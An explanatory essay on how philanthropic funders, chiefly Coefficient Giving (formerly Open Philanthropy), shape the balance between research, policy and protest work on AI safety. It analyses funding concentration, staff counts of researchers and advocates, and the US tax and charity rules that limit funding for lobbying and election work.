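# How funders shape the balance between inside and outside work on AI safety

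## Inside work, outside work and who pays for them

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. Some people in the field work for governments or AI companies. Many others depend on philanthropy, and most of that money comes from a few donors. The largest share goes through one adviser, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main client is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Because so few people decide what to fund, their preferences and concerns, and the laws that govern their giving, affect which methods the field can try.

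People in the field often sort those methods into an "inside game" and an "outside game", terms that animal-welfare campaigners used before them.

### What counts as inside and outside

Inside work is any effort to influence AI through research, expert advice, government posts or private contact with companies and officials. *The invisible side of AI governance*, a 2026 essay by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), gives a small example from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which AI companies publicly answer a list of questions. The essay says CeSIA worked on the list and made sure it covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a model's risks become unreasonable. It also describes how the group gains this kind of influence. Staff find out what an official is working on that month and send a short note about it, even when the topic isn't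 their main concern. Weeks or months later, the official calls them with a question closer to that concern. According to the author, about 70% of CeSIA's work is out of public view, in memos and letters to a single policymaker.

Outside work is any effort to influence AI through public pressure, such as campaigns, constituent organising, election spending and protest. In 2025 Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He had earlier attended a brief protest by PauseAI, a network of local groups that calls for a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI systems, and found it frustrating. He argued in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that companies respond to people who come every day and make themselves annoying. His method depended on attention and the company's discomfort, whereas CeSIA's depends on an official's trust.

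Protest groups also differ in their tactics. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, while Stop AI practises civil disobedience. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested three Stop AI protesters in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. A donor might fund PauseAI but refuse to fund Stop AI.

ControlAI is harder to classify as inside or outside work. It is a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against such systems, then informing everyone who matters in the democratic process and persuading them to take a stance. ControlAI (2026) reported that its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. It also reported 14 videos made with online creators and more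 than 160,000 messages from constituents to US and British lawmakers. The group once hired a blimp to fly over an AI summit, but it organises no demonstrations.

Observers disagree about whether ControlAI is an inside or outside group. Transformer describes its strategy as closer to the inside game, while the CeSIA essay treats it, along with PauseAI, as representative of the outsiders. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 UK parliamentarians who had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026, and credited public emails with only five to ten of those signatures. The count deserves some caution because both authors belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found, and the figures come largely from ControlAI. If the count is roughly right, the group's British results come mostly from private meetings, even if its advertising looks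 like outside work. The labels fit activities better than organisations, so sorting grants by recipient will misclassify some of the money.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving researches many causes, including AI, and recommends grants to donors. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs some funds itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whose stated priorities include legal restrictions on AI development. The Future of Life Institute makes grants and campaigns in its own name. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in AI training. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, combines grants on subjects such as AI misuse with for-profit investing. Manifund runs a public platform on which "regrantors", who each control part of a budget,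 decide independently what to support. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made AI resilience one of its causes.

These eight funders are less independent of one another than the list suggests, and may hold rather fewer than eight distinct views about what deserves a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund is part of EA Funds, whose *Grantmaking approach* acknowledges heavy influence from Coefficient Giving and from GiveWell, the charity evaluator out of which Coefficient Giving grew. Some funders also pass money to each other.

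### How a grant is made

The adviser has to work within each donor's preferences and restrictions. The adviser's staff find most grantees themselves and occasionally issue an open call for proposals.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. An investigator talks to a promising group and writes a short note for senior colleagues, partly to avoid asking the group for detailed information about a grant that is unlikely to be approved. If the colleagues agree, the investigator begins a fuller investigation, which typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, on questions such as what the money would buy and what might go wrong. The investigator then submits a longer case to a manager and the leadership, who often decide within two weeks. Coefficient Giving calls approval at this stage "conditional approval".

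Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the staff, generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to a body that does, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a charity that holds a donor-advised fund. In a donor-advised fund, the donor has already given the money to the charity and keeps only the right to suggest where it goes. The paying body, which owns the money, becomes formally involved only when it receives the recommendation. It then carries out legal checks and accepts or declines.

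Good Ventures almost always accepts the grants proposed to it. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. The figure doesn't show that donors have little influence, because it covers only proposals that reached conditional approval, and by then the investigator has had months to consider what the donor will accept. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* names Tuna as chair, and Moskovitz as a member, of the boards of both the LLC and its sister research organisation. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes in its interview with Tuna that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Investigators can therefore learn the donors' preferences long before any formal vote.

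Recommendations to other donors are less certain to be funded. Open Philanthropy's staff have said that the outside donors they advised on AI and other catastrophic risks declined most of their recommendations, though enough accepted that the groups often still found funding. The 99.5% figure must exclude most of these referrals, or it would be lower.

After paying a grant, the investigator checks in with the group, commonly every six months. Near the end of the grant, the funder investigates the group again if it is eligible for renewal, paying more attention to what the group has achieved since the last investigation. By then the group's leaders know what the funder asked about and praised, and they plan the next application accordingly.

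### What "Open Philanthropy funded it" leaves out

Sources describe Open Philanthropy's role in one early grant differently. In August 2015 the Future of Life Institute received $1,186,000 for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* page says Open Philanthropy "awarded" the money. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* says Open Philanthropy made the grant, while Open Philanthropy wrote on its own website that it had "recommended" the grant.

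The organization that recommends a grant may not be the one that pays it. Helen Toner, who managed Open Philanthropy's grantmaking process at the time, wrote in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that since mid-2015 most grants had come from a donor-advised fund over which Open Philanthropy had no final control. Its staff continued to write that they had "made a grant" when the fund paid on their advice. Recipients still seem to find the arrangement puzzling, since one of the first questions in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* is why a grant comes from an entity with a different name.

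The shorthand "Open Philanthropy funded X" did little harm while Good Ventures accepted nearly every recommendation, but it misleads once the adviser and the donor want different things. It could mean that Good Ventures paid, or that another donor paid after a recommendation Good Ventures would have refused. "Open Philanthropy did not fund X" is even more ambiguous, because it is true if the staff never came across X, if they investigated it and thought it weak, or if they admired it but could find no donor willing to pay. Open Philanthropy has helped move other donors' money to groups that Good Ventures had stopped supporting, so anyone who treats Good Ventures' refusals as the judgement of Open Philanthropy's staff will get those cases wrong.

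### From one main donor toward several

Elon Musk was the first large donor to the field's first big grant round, and Open Philanthropy added to his funding. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that the Future of Life Institute had chosen 37 research teams for the round, to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy was then still a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, and it became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

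Coefficient Giving's early AI grants went mainly to training programmes and new research centres, which its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes to the small size of the field. There was also little outside work to fund. ControlAI and PauseAI date from 2023 and Stop AI from 2024, so for roughly the first eight years a funder who wanted to back a public campaign about AI extinction risk would probably have had to start one. It is difficult to tell from the dates alone how far the lack of money explains the lack of campaigns.

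Other sources of money appeared over the same years, including the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017, the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019 and Manifund in 2023. Open Philanthropy also began to advise more donors. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) acknowledges that for most of its history the organisation had worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, it also turned its internal programmes, including AI, into funds that any donor can join.

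The change affected AI funding less than the announcement might suggest. In 2025, outside donors gave more than $200 million of the more than $1 billion that went through Coefficient Giving across all causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in November 2025 that most of the outside money from the previous two years had gone to global health. Critics have estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of all the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team denied that this was true of the team's own work but didn't give another figure.

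### Where preferences enter

A donor's limits apply first and probably matter most. If Good Ventures does not want to fund some kind of campaign, an investigator has little reason to spend three months investigating one unless another donor is ready to fund it. New donors to the multi-donor funds can also set limits by joining the global health fund but not the AI fund.

Whom funders hire can also affect which groups they find. Toner described programme officers as people immersed in their fields, who often hear of opportunities from others working there. An officer with a background in policy research is likely to hear about a new think tank sooner than about a volunteer group planning a march.

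In 2017 Open Philanthropy used a "50/40/10" rule for approving grants internally. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% was at the officer's discretion, so an officer could in principle fund a protest group that no colleague supported. Even those grants had to pass basic checks for risks to Open Philanthropy itself, which outside work is more likely to fail than a research fellowship.

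It matters which legal entity makes a grant, because some can fund lobbying far more freely than others. Grants that involve lobbying can also carry reporting requirements that most grants do not.

At renewal, funders may favor outside work instead, because its results are easier to show. A campaign can show a grant investigator its press coverage and signatures, while an adviser to ministers may have only a confidential memo. The CeSIA essay warns funders that such invisible work may be underfunded as a result. Grantees' own choices also matter. A group that expects its funder to dislike protest can drop the idea before writing a proposal, and grants databases won't record that decision.

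## How AI safety money divides between research, policy and advocacy

Funders publish enough to show who gives money to AI safety, but much less about which kinds of work the money funds. The fullest recent list, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, November 1 version), gives one figure for each funder's AI safety donations in 2025 and another for 2026. Many of these figures are the compilers' best guesses from public information.

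### How much comes from one adviser

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | 2026, expected ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
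| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 3% | 53 | 3% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes quick grants when timing matters. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, lets several donors share one panel of evaluators. The five smaller funders include Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

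Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and it works equally well for donors. It is the sum of the squared shares, so it equals 1 if one funder gives everything and approaches 0 if many small funders give equal amounts. For 2025 the index is 0.54 (0.72² + 0.11² + 0.06² + 0.05² and so on), and Coefficient's 72% share accounts for 0.52 of that. AI safety funding in 2025 was therefore slightly more concentrated than if two donors had split it evenly, which would give an index of 0.50.

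The index drops to 0.33 on the 2026 figures, about what three equal funders would produce. Coefficient's share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because other funders grow faster or start from nothing. The figures for those other funders are the least reliable in the table. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising AI resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by November. Without the Foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62% and the index 0.42.

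The estimate for Longview has also changed. In an earlier edition of the bulletin, the compilers estimated that Longview would give $350 million in 2026, by doubling its giving in the first half of the year. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. With the $350 million estimate, Coefficient's share would be 50% and the index 0.30. Concentration therefore seems to have fallen, but the size of the fall depends on estimates that have changed by $100 million or more within a few months. Under any of these estimates, Coefficient still directs at least about half the money.

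### What the table leaves out and counts twice

Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 is the total of the published grants from two of its funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund gave $324 million, and a fund for global catastrophic risks in general gave the other $85 million, some of which may be unrelated to AI. However, the published lists also leave out some grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, more than the database shows for the whole AI fund.

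The gap is much wider for 2026. By mid-October the two lists showed about $287 million for the year, less than the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August alone. The missing grants included $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical research lab. A year's commitments can also greatly exceed what grantees spend that year, because some grants cover several years. Redwood's covers two, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three.

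Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026. About half of that is allocated to global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. This $1 billion is separate from Coefficient's AI money, though the two are easy to confuse.

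Some money appears in two rows. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund judges that these overlaps do not change the overall picture, and the rows most exposed to them are small. A shared donor matters slightly more. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, alongside $34 million from Jaan Tallinn. Counting that $29 million in Coefficient's row instead would raise the row's share from 54% to 56%.

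Manifund's table of grants leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which it lists under "Not included" with eight grants in 2025 that total $7.1 million. Adding these grants would lower Coefficient's 2025 share by only about one percentage point. The omission matters more for measuring outside work, because the institute campaigns in its own name and a table of grants doesn't include what it spends on that. The institute also runs a programme that pays people who make online content about AI risk, but it doesn't publish the grant sizes.

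The table leaves out election money. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, described pro-safety political committees as a major funding force in that year's US midterms, and Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported the same trend. An estimate of the field's 2026 spending on outside work based on the table would therefore miss what may be the largest part.

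### What the grants pay for

In March, Coefficient Giving published a partial breakdown of its 2025 giving by type of work. It reported that its technical AI safety team had made over 200 grants worth $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. These grants made up about 45% of the $351 million total. The remaining roughly $194 million went to security and fieldbuilding, which could include both courses for engineers and fellowships for policy staff. Neither category obviously includes public campaigns, though Coefficient may still have funded some.

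The grants that Coefficient chose to highlight in 2026 also lean toward research. Those for Resolution, Redwood, Epoch AI and a planned institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety total about $308 million. In the same announcement, Coefficient said it had recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. But funders choose which grants to highlight partly for how they look, and may prefer not to advertise those for politically contentious work.

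In its March letter, Coefficient Giving called its approach to AI "diversified" and said that it had no single theory of how to make AI go well. It meant that it was spreading its funding across different possible futures, including one in which powerful AI arrives very early. A funder can diversify in this way and still spend most of its money on research.

Grants databases do not help much with the remaining questions. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, the list of grants in this area from before the renaming, gives each grant's recipient, focus area, amount and date. It does not record the type of activity, and grant titles are often too vague to show it. For example, a $461,069 grant to Training for Good paid for "Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship". That could reasonably be counted as training, policy or general support, and the choice would change the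 totals.

A newer database covers far more funders but has the same weakness. *Announcing Trace* describes a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, across more than 4,500 grants and 1,800 recipients. Users can group the funding by funder or cause area, but neither separates a lobbying campaign from a research paper on the same subject. Manifund's *Trace* warns that AI assigned most of the cause tags and may have got some wrong. It also fills gaps with guesses where a fund doesn't report its grants. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, only 9% of the estimated total comes from listed grants.

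Such databases probably undercount advocacy in particular. *EA Grants Database*, a similar project, draws only on funders that publish their figures, and donors have more reason to keep political gifts private than research grants. Lobbying money often goes to 501(c)(4) groups, which do not have to name their donors publicly. Super PACs name their donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission, but the sources Manifund lists for Trace include tax filings and no election filings. Databases also miss some advocacy by mixed-purpose groups. If a think tank spends a fifth of a general grant on meeting legislators, the database still shows a grant to a think tank.

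Correcting the public record would add a great deal of research money, along with any missing advocacy money. The known omissions from Coefficient's 2026 lists are research grants, and those to Resolution, Redwood and the mathematics institute alone total about $240 million, as much as the AI fund's whole published list for the year.

### Counting people instead of dollars

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems, because tactics are easier to infer from a job title than from a grant title. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the lobbying group Center for AI Policy, counted the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

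He worked from organisations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn. He counted anyone called a "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and anyone called a "government relations associate", "communications director" or "engagement specialist" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to the work of the people around them, and counted some people as half-time because they also worked on other subjects. He included people who favoured some kind of active AI governance, even if they would not describe themselves as working on AI safety.

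Green-Lowe left out everyone in technical alignment research and anyone at organisations that mainly recruit, raise funds or run conferences. He also excluded government employees, most full-time students, and professors with no link to a policy or advocacy institute. He did not count his own group's ten staff because they expected to lose their jobs. He omitted Epoch AI's 22 staff because he was unsure that governance was their main purpose, and researchers at British institutions because he was counting only US work.

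He did not publish the list of names, partly because some organisations prefer to look like mainstream think tanks, so nobody can check individual decisions without asking him for it. He estimated that the true ratio under his method was between three and four. Readers can check how much the result depends on his rules by using the numbers he gave for the groups he left out.

| Rule | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
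|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add his own group's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British institutions | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Make all three additions | 288.5 | 65.75 | 4.4 |
| Researchers advocate 10% of the time, half as effectively | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
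| Researchers advocate 10% of the time, equally effectively | 182.25 | 76 | 2.4 |

Green-Lowe proposed the half-effectiveness adjustment himself, in round numbers, and called the result "still almost 3:1". He argued that part-time advocates get less practice, lack the contacts and paid information services that full-time lobbyists use, and are often temperamentally better suited to research. He also thought some researchers overestimate how many policymakers their papers reach. He may be right, but he offered no data for the 10% figure or the one-half adjustment.

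Researchers would have to spend a little over a third of their time on equally effective advocacy for research and advocacy to balance. If their advocacy were half as effective, they would need to spend nearly half their time on it. Some policy analysts in Washington may well do that, but the average researcher in the count seems unlikely to. The finding that researchers outnumber advocates is therefore fairly robust, though the exact ratio is not.

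The ratio also does not directly measure the balance between inside and outside work, because Green-Lowe counts a government relations associate who meets congressional staff in private as an advocate, although that is inside work. He did not separate private lobbying from public communication. If, for illustration, half of his 55.75 advocates did inside work, inside workers would outnumber outside workers by about eight to one. His count excludes technical researchers and government staff, who also do inside work, and including them would widen the gap. It also omits the unpaid volunteers on whom protest groups rely.

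The difference in money could be larger or smaller than the difference in staff, because a campaign can spend most of its budget on advertising and a technical lab may spend heavily on computing power.

### When researchers count as part of a campaign

Other critics think the same network of organisations does too much advocacy. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of AI or a moratorium on it. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

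The figure combines several donors and several kinds of work. Some of the money to study a risk goes to technical research that never reaches the public, and Coefficient gave $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025 alone. Sacks needed the amount that donors spent on changing public opinion and some evidence that opinion moved as a result, but a total for the whole network provides neither.

Weiss-Blatt and Green-Lowe differ mainly over how to classify think tanks. She maps an institute that publishes arguments for regulation as part of a campaign. He would count most of its staff as researchers, and complain that few of them ever try to persuade a legislator in person. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a policy paper can shift a debate without its author meeting anyone in government, and the author's employer may have chosen the topic because it wants a law. Two figures for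 "advocacy" in this field may therefore not be comparable, since one may include such institutes and the other may not.

### Why a small share does not prove neglect

A protest group that spent $1 million in 2025 would have accounted for less than 0.2% of the $566 million in the funder table. But equal budgets for protest and research would make little sense, because protest costs much less. Volunteers can organise a march for the price of placards and train tickets, whereas Coefficient Giving encourages research groups to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries.

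Shares also don't show how much total funding has grown. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Two per cent of the 2025 total would be about $11 million, so a tactic with a very small share today could still have more money than the whole field spent in 2017.

To a donor, a tactic is neglected if an extra dollar would do more good there than in its current use. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to apply this test across its causes, moving money until the last dollar in each fund does about equal good. How much good a dollar does also depends on what others already fund. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because that subject is less neglected than others. By the same reasoning, a funder could decline to pay for AI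 campaigns because trade unions, parents' groups or political donors already support them, but it would need to show that those campaigns address the same risks.

Green-Lowe argued that the ratio of researchers to advocates was wrong. He reasoned that AI governance research supports advocacy, so its value depends on how many advocates there are to use it. He gave the example of a building site. A crew of 1,000 gains a lot from one surveyor, but on a site with one carpenter and five surveyors, a surveyor should retrain as a carpenter, even if the training takes six months. He thought the field resembled the second site and that as many academic researchers as possible should move into advocacy.

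The argument assumes that governance research has little effect except through advocates. If officials and companies read the research and act on it, researchers are doing some of the advocates' work themselves. Any number of advocates in any country can also use a good paper, now or in ten years. Green-Lowe replied by challenging researchers to name the officials they had spoken to that month and say what those officials would now do differently. The challenge is fair, and the answers would be better evidence of neglect than the staff count is.

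Evidence about unfunded proposals would help too, but outsiders rarely see it. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announced a public database of funding opportunities, nobody outside a project can tell whether it has all the money it needs or is about to run out. The site's first grant round gives some idea of the unmet demand. Manifund reports that the round received 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91, and the $1 million available went to 33. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round, although some may have found money elsewhere. Those totals cover AI safety projects of every kind, so small research projects may have been as short of money as campaigns.

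Funders can also be limited by staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is the main thing preventing it from doing more. An investigator with a few free weeks can evaluate either a lab that could use $70 million or a protest group that could use $200,000. The investigator might choose the lab even if they thought each dollar would do more good at the protest group.

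## How tax and charity law raise the cost of funding advocacy

In the United States, donors get tax relief for gifts to a research institute, but not for gifts to a group that lobbies without limit or campaigns in elections. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), the limits on an organisation's political work are generally stricter when the organisation and its donors receive larger tax benefits.

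### What each legal form may pay for

| Legal form | Lobbying on legislation | Elections | Can donors deduct gifts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, a 501(c)(3) with broad support | Yes, up to a limit | No | Yes |
| Private foundation, a 501(c)(3) with one or a few donors | Not directly, but it may support charities that lobby | No | Yes, up to a lower share of income |
| Donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity | It may support charities that lobby | No | Yes |
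| 501(c)(4) | Yes, without limit | Yes, if this is not its main activity | No |
| Super PAC | Generally outside its purpose | Yes, without limit, but not in coordination with candidates | No |

All five may pay for some public communication, but charities may not support or oppose candidates at all. A public charity may register voters or publish candidates' answers to a broad questionnaire, provided it does so without favoring any candidate or party. It may not endorse anyone, give to a campaign or set up a political committee. A charity could break the rule even without endorsing anyone if, during a campaign, it widely distributed a scorecard that covered only candidates' votes on AI.

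A 501(c)(4) may make lobbying its only activity. It may also support candidates, and the Joint Committee's staff describe a group that spends up to half its money on elections and the rest on issue advocacy. How to measure a group's main activity remains uncertain.

A charity that holds a donor-advised fund owes a 20% tax on any money it pays from the fund to an individual, or to anyone for a non-charitable purpose, according to the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service in the Federal Register (2023). Ordinary grants to public charities are exempt. The fund could therefore support a charity that organises protests without triggering the tax, but paying a hunger striker's living costs would trigger it.

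In the same notice, the two agencies proposed new rules, which would bar the use of donor-advised funds for lobbying or campaigns, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Proposed IRS Regulations of Donor Advised Funds Fall Short, Critics Say*. The rules were still not final in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*. A strict version would matter in AI safety because a donor-advised fund paid most of Open Philanthropy's early grants.

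### How much a charity may lobby

In tax law, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. Direct lobbying is contact with legislators or their staff about a bill. Grassroots lobbying is an appeal to the public about a bill, typically one that asks people to contact their legislators. "Grassroots" refers to the audience, so a think tank with no members does grassroots lobbying if it runs an advertisement that makes this kind of appeal.

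By default, a charity may lobby as long as lobbying is "no substantial part" of what it does. No statute defines "substantial". One court decided that lobbying was substantial when it made up roughly 16 to 20% of a charity's spending. Another decided that lobbying was not substantial when it made up less than 5% of a charity's activities, and a third refused to rely on percentages.

Most public charities can avoid this uncertainty by filing a one-page form that places them under section 501(h) of the tax code, which sets the limit in dollars. The limit depends on what the charity spends on its mission in a year, excluding fundraising and some capital costs. A charity that spends $2 million would calculate it as follows.

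| Part of the year's spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total | | $250,000 |

The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the same bands, and Political Law Briefing (2026) confirms that grassroots lobbying may take up at most a quarter of the total, here $62,500. Direct lobbying has no such sub-limit, so the charity may spend 12.5% of its budget on meetings with legislators but only about 3% on asking voters to write to the same legislators. This rule favours inside work even when both methods have the same aim and cost the same.

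A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. If its lobbying normally exceeds 150% of either limit, measured over four years, it loses its tax exemption. For the $2 million charity, 150% of the grassroots limit is $93,750 a year. It could lose its exemption by spending $100,000 a year on appeals to the public, even if it did no other lobbying and so stayed $150,000 below the overall limit.

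The lobbying limits are a smaller share of a large charity's budget. The overall limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. The grassroots limit is a quarter of the overall limit, so no charity under section 501(h) may spend more than $250,000 on grassroots lobbying without paying the tax. Congress set these amounts in 1976 and has never adjusted them for inflation, though prices have risen more than fivefold since.

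Much inside work doesn't count towards the limits. A charity's staff may press a regulator or the White House for stricter AI rules as often as they like, provided they don't ask officials to support or oppose legislation. They may also publish a nonpartisan analysis of a bill.

Section 501(h) helps charities that rely on volunteers, because its dollar limits on lobbying apply only to spending. Under the default test, the IRS also considers volunteers' time. If a thousand volunteers call Congress about a bill, only what the charity spends on organising them counts towards the 501(h) limits.

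### What a million dollars of shares costs the donor

Suppose a donor holds $1 million of listed shares that she bought many years ago for almost nothing. If she sold them, she would pay the top federal rate of 20% on the gain plus a 3.8% tax on investment income, and keep $762,000. She gives up that amount if she donates the shares instead, before counting any tax the gift saves or adds. State taxes would change the figures.

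If she gives the shares to a public charity, she owes no tax on the gain and can deduct their full value from her income. Two changes have made the deduction slightly less valuable since the start of 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026) explains that a deduction now saves people in the top bracket 35 cents on the dollar, down from 37. Under the second change, donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*, 2025).

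An older rule limits deductions for gifts of shares to 30% of the donor's income in a year, so she needs an income of about $3.33 million to deduct the whole gift that year. If she makes no other gifts, the 0.5% rule then reduces her deduction by $16,667. She saves 35% of the remaining $983,333, or about $344,000, and the gift costs her $418,000.

A gift of the same shares to a 501(c)(4) costs her $762,000. She gets no deduction, but she still avoids tax on the gain and owes no gift tax. The group can usually sell the shares tax-free as well, although it may owe 21% tax on some or all of the gain if it spends money on elections.

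A political committee is the most expensive recipient. The tax code treats a donor who gives it shares as if she had sold them, so she owes $238,000 in tax on top of the $762,000 she has given up.

| Recipient of $1 million in shares | Tax on the gain | Tax saved by deduction | Cost to the donor | Cost per dollar received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity | $0 | $344,000 | $418,000 | $0.42 |
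| 501(c)(4) | $0 | $0 | $762,000 | $0.76 |
| Political committee | $238,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1.00 |

At these rates, a 501(c)(4) would have to do about 1.8 times as much good per dollar received as a charity to be an equally good use of her money, and a super PAC about 2.4 times as much. Open Philanthropy did hold 501(c)(4) groups to a higher bar. The ratios fall to about 1.5 and 1.9 for a donor who would otherwise have kept the shares until death, because heirs owe no income tax on gains from before they inherit.

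The tax penalty for funding a lobbying group is heaviest for donors with high incomes who give moderately, and can disappear for someone who gives away most of a fortune. A founder whose wealth is mostly in unsold shares, including shares in AI companies, can have a small taxable income and therefore a low limit on deductions. Donors can carry unused deductions forward for only five years, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). If a founder already gives away more than she can ever deduct, giving another $1 million to a charity brings no further deduction and costs her $762,000, the same as giving it to a 501(c)(4).

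Such donors can't take back money they have already put into a foundation or a donor-advised fund, and neither vehicle may give it to a super PAC. They have to pay for election work out of whatever they still own personally.

### What private foundations may do about lobbying

A private foundation such as Good Ventures has no lobbying allowance. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists lobbying and election spending among the payments that incur a penalty tax. The foundation owes 20% of the payment, plus another 100% if it doesn't try to recover the money and prevent a repeat.

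A foundation may support a public charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the grant for lobbying. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it does a little lobbying on state mental health law. The foundation makes a general grant, the charity later uses it for that lobbying, and the foundation owes no tax on the grant. Earmarking requires an oral or written agreement that the money will pay for lobbying, so a grant isn't earmarked just because the foundation knows the charity lobbies.

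The IRS's *INFO 2004-0169* (2004) explains the slightly stricter rule for grants to particular projects. Suppose a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI regulation, of which $100,000 will go to lobbying. A foundation may give up to $400,000, the part of the budget that isn't lobbying, if it has a signed budget and no reason to doubt it. It doesn't have to ask who else is paying, so two foundations could give $250,000 each and together fund the whole project, including the lobbying. If the charity then spends more on lobbying than it budgeted, the foundations owe no tax for that year, but they have reason to doubt the next budget.

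Foundations may also fund a 501(c)(4)'s work other than lobbying, though with more paperwork. They must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the group doesn't lobby with the money, and must obtain reports on how the group spent it. For example, a foundation could fund a 501(c)(4)'s public lectures on AI risk, but not its campaign for a bill.

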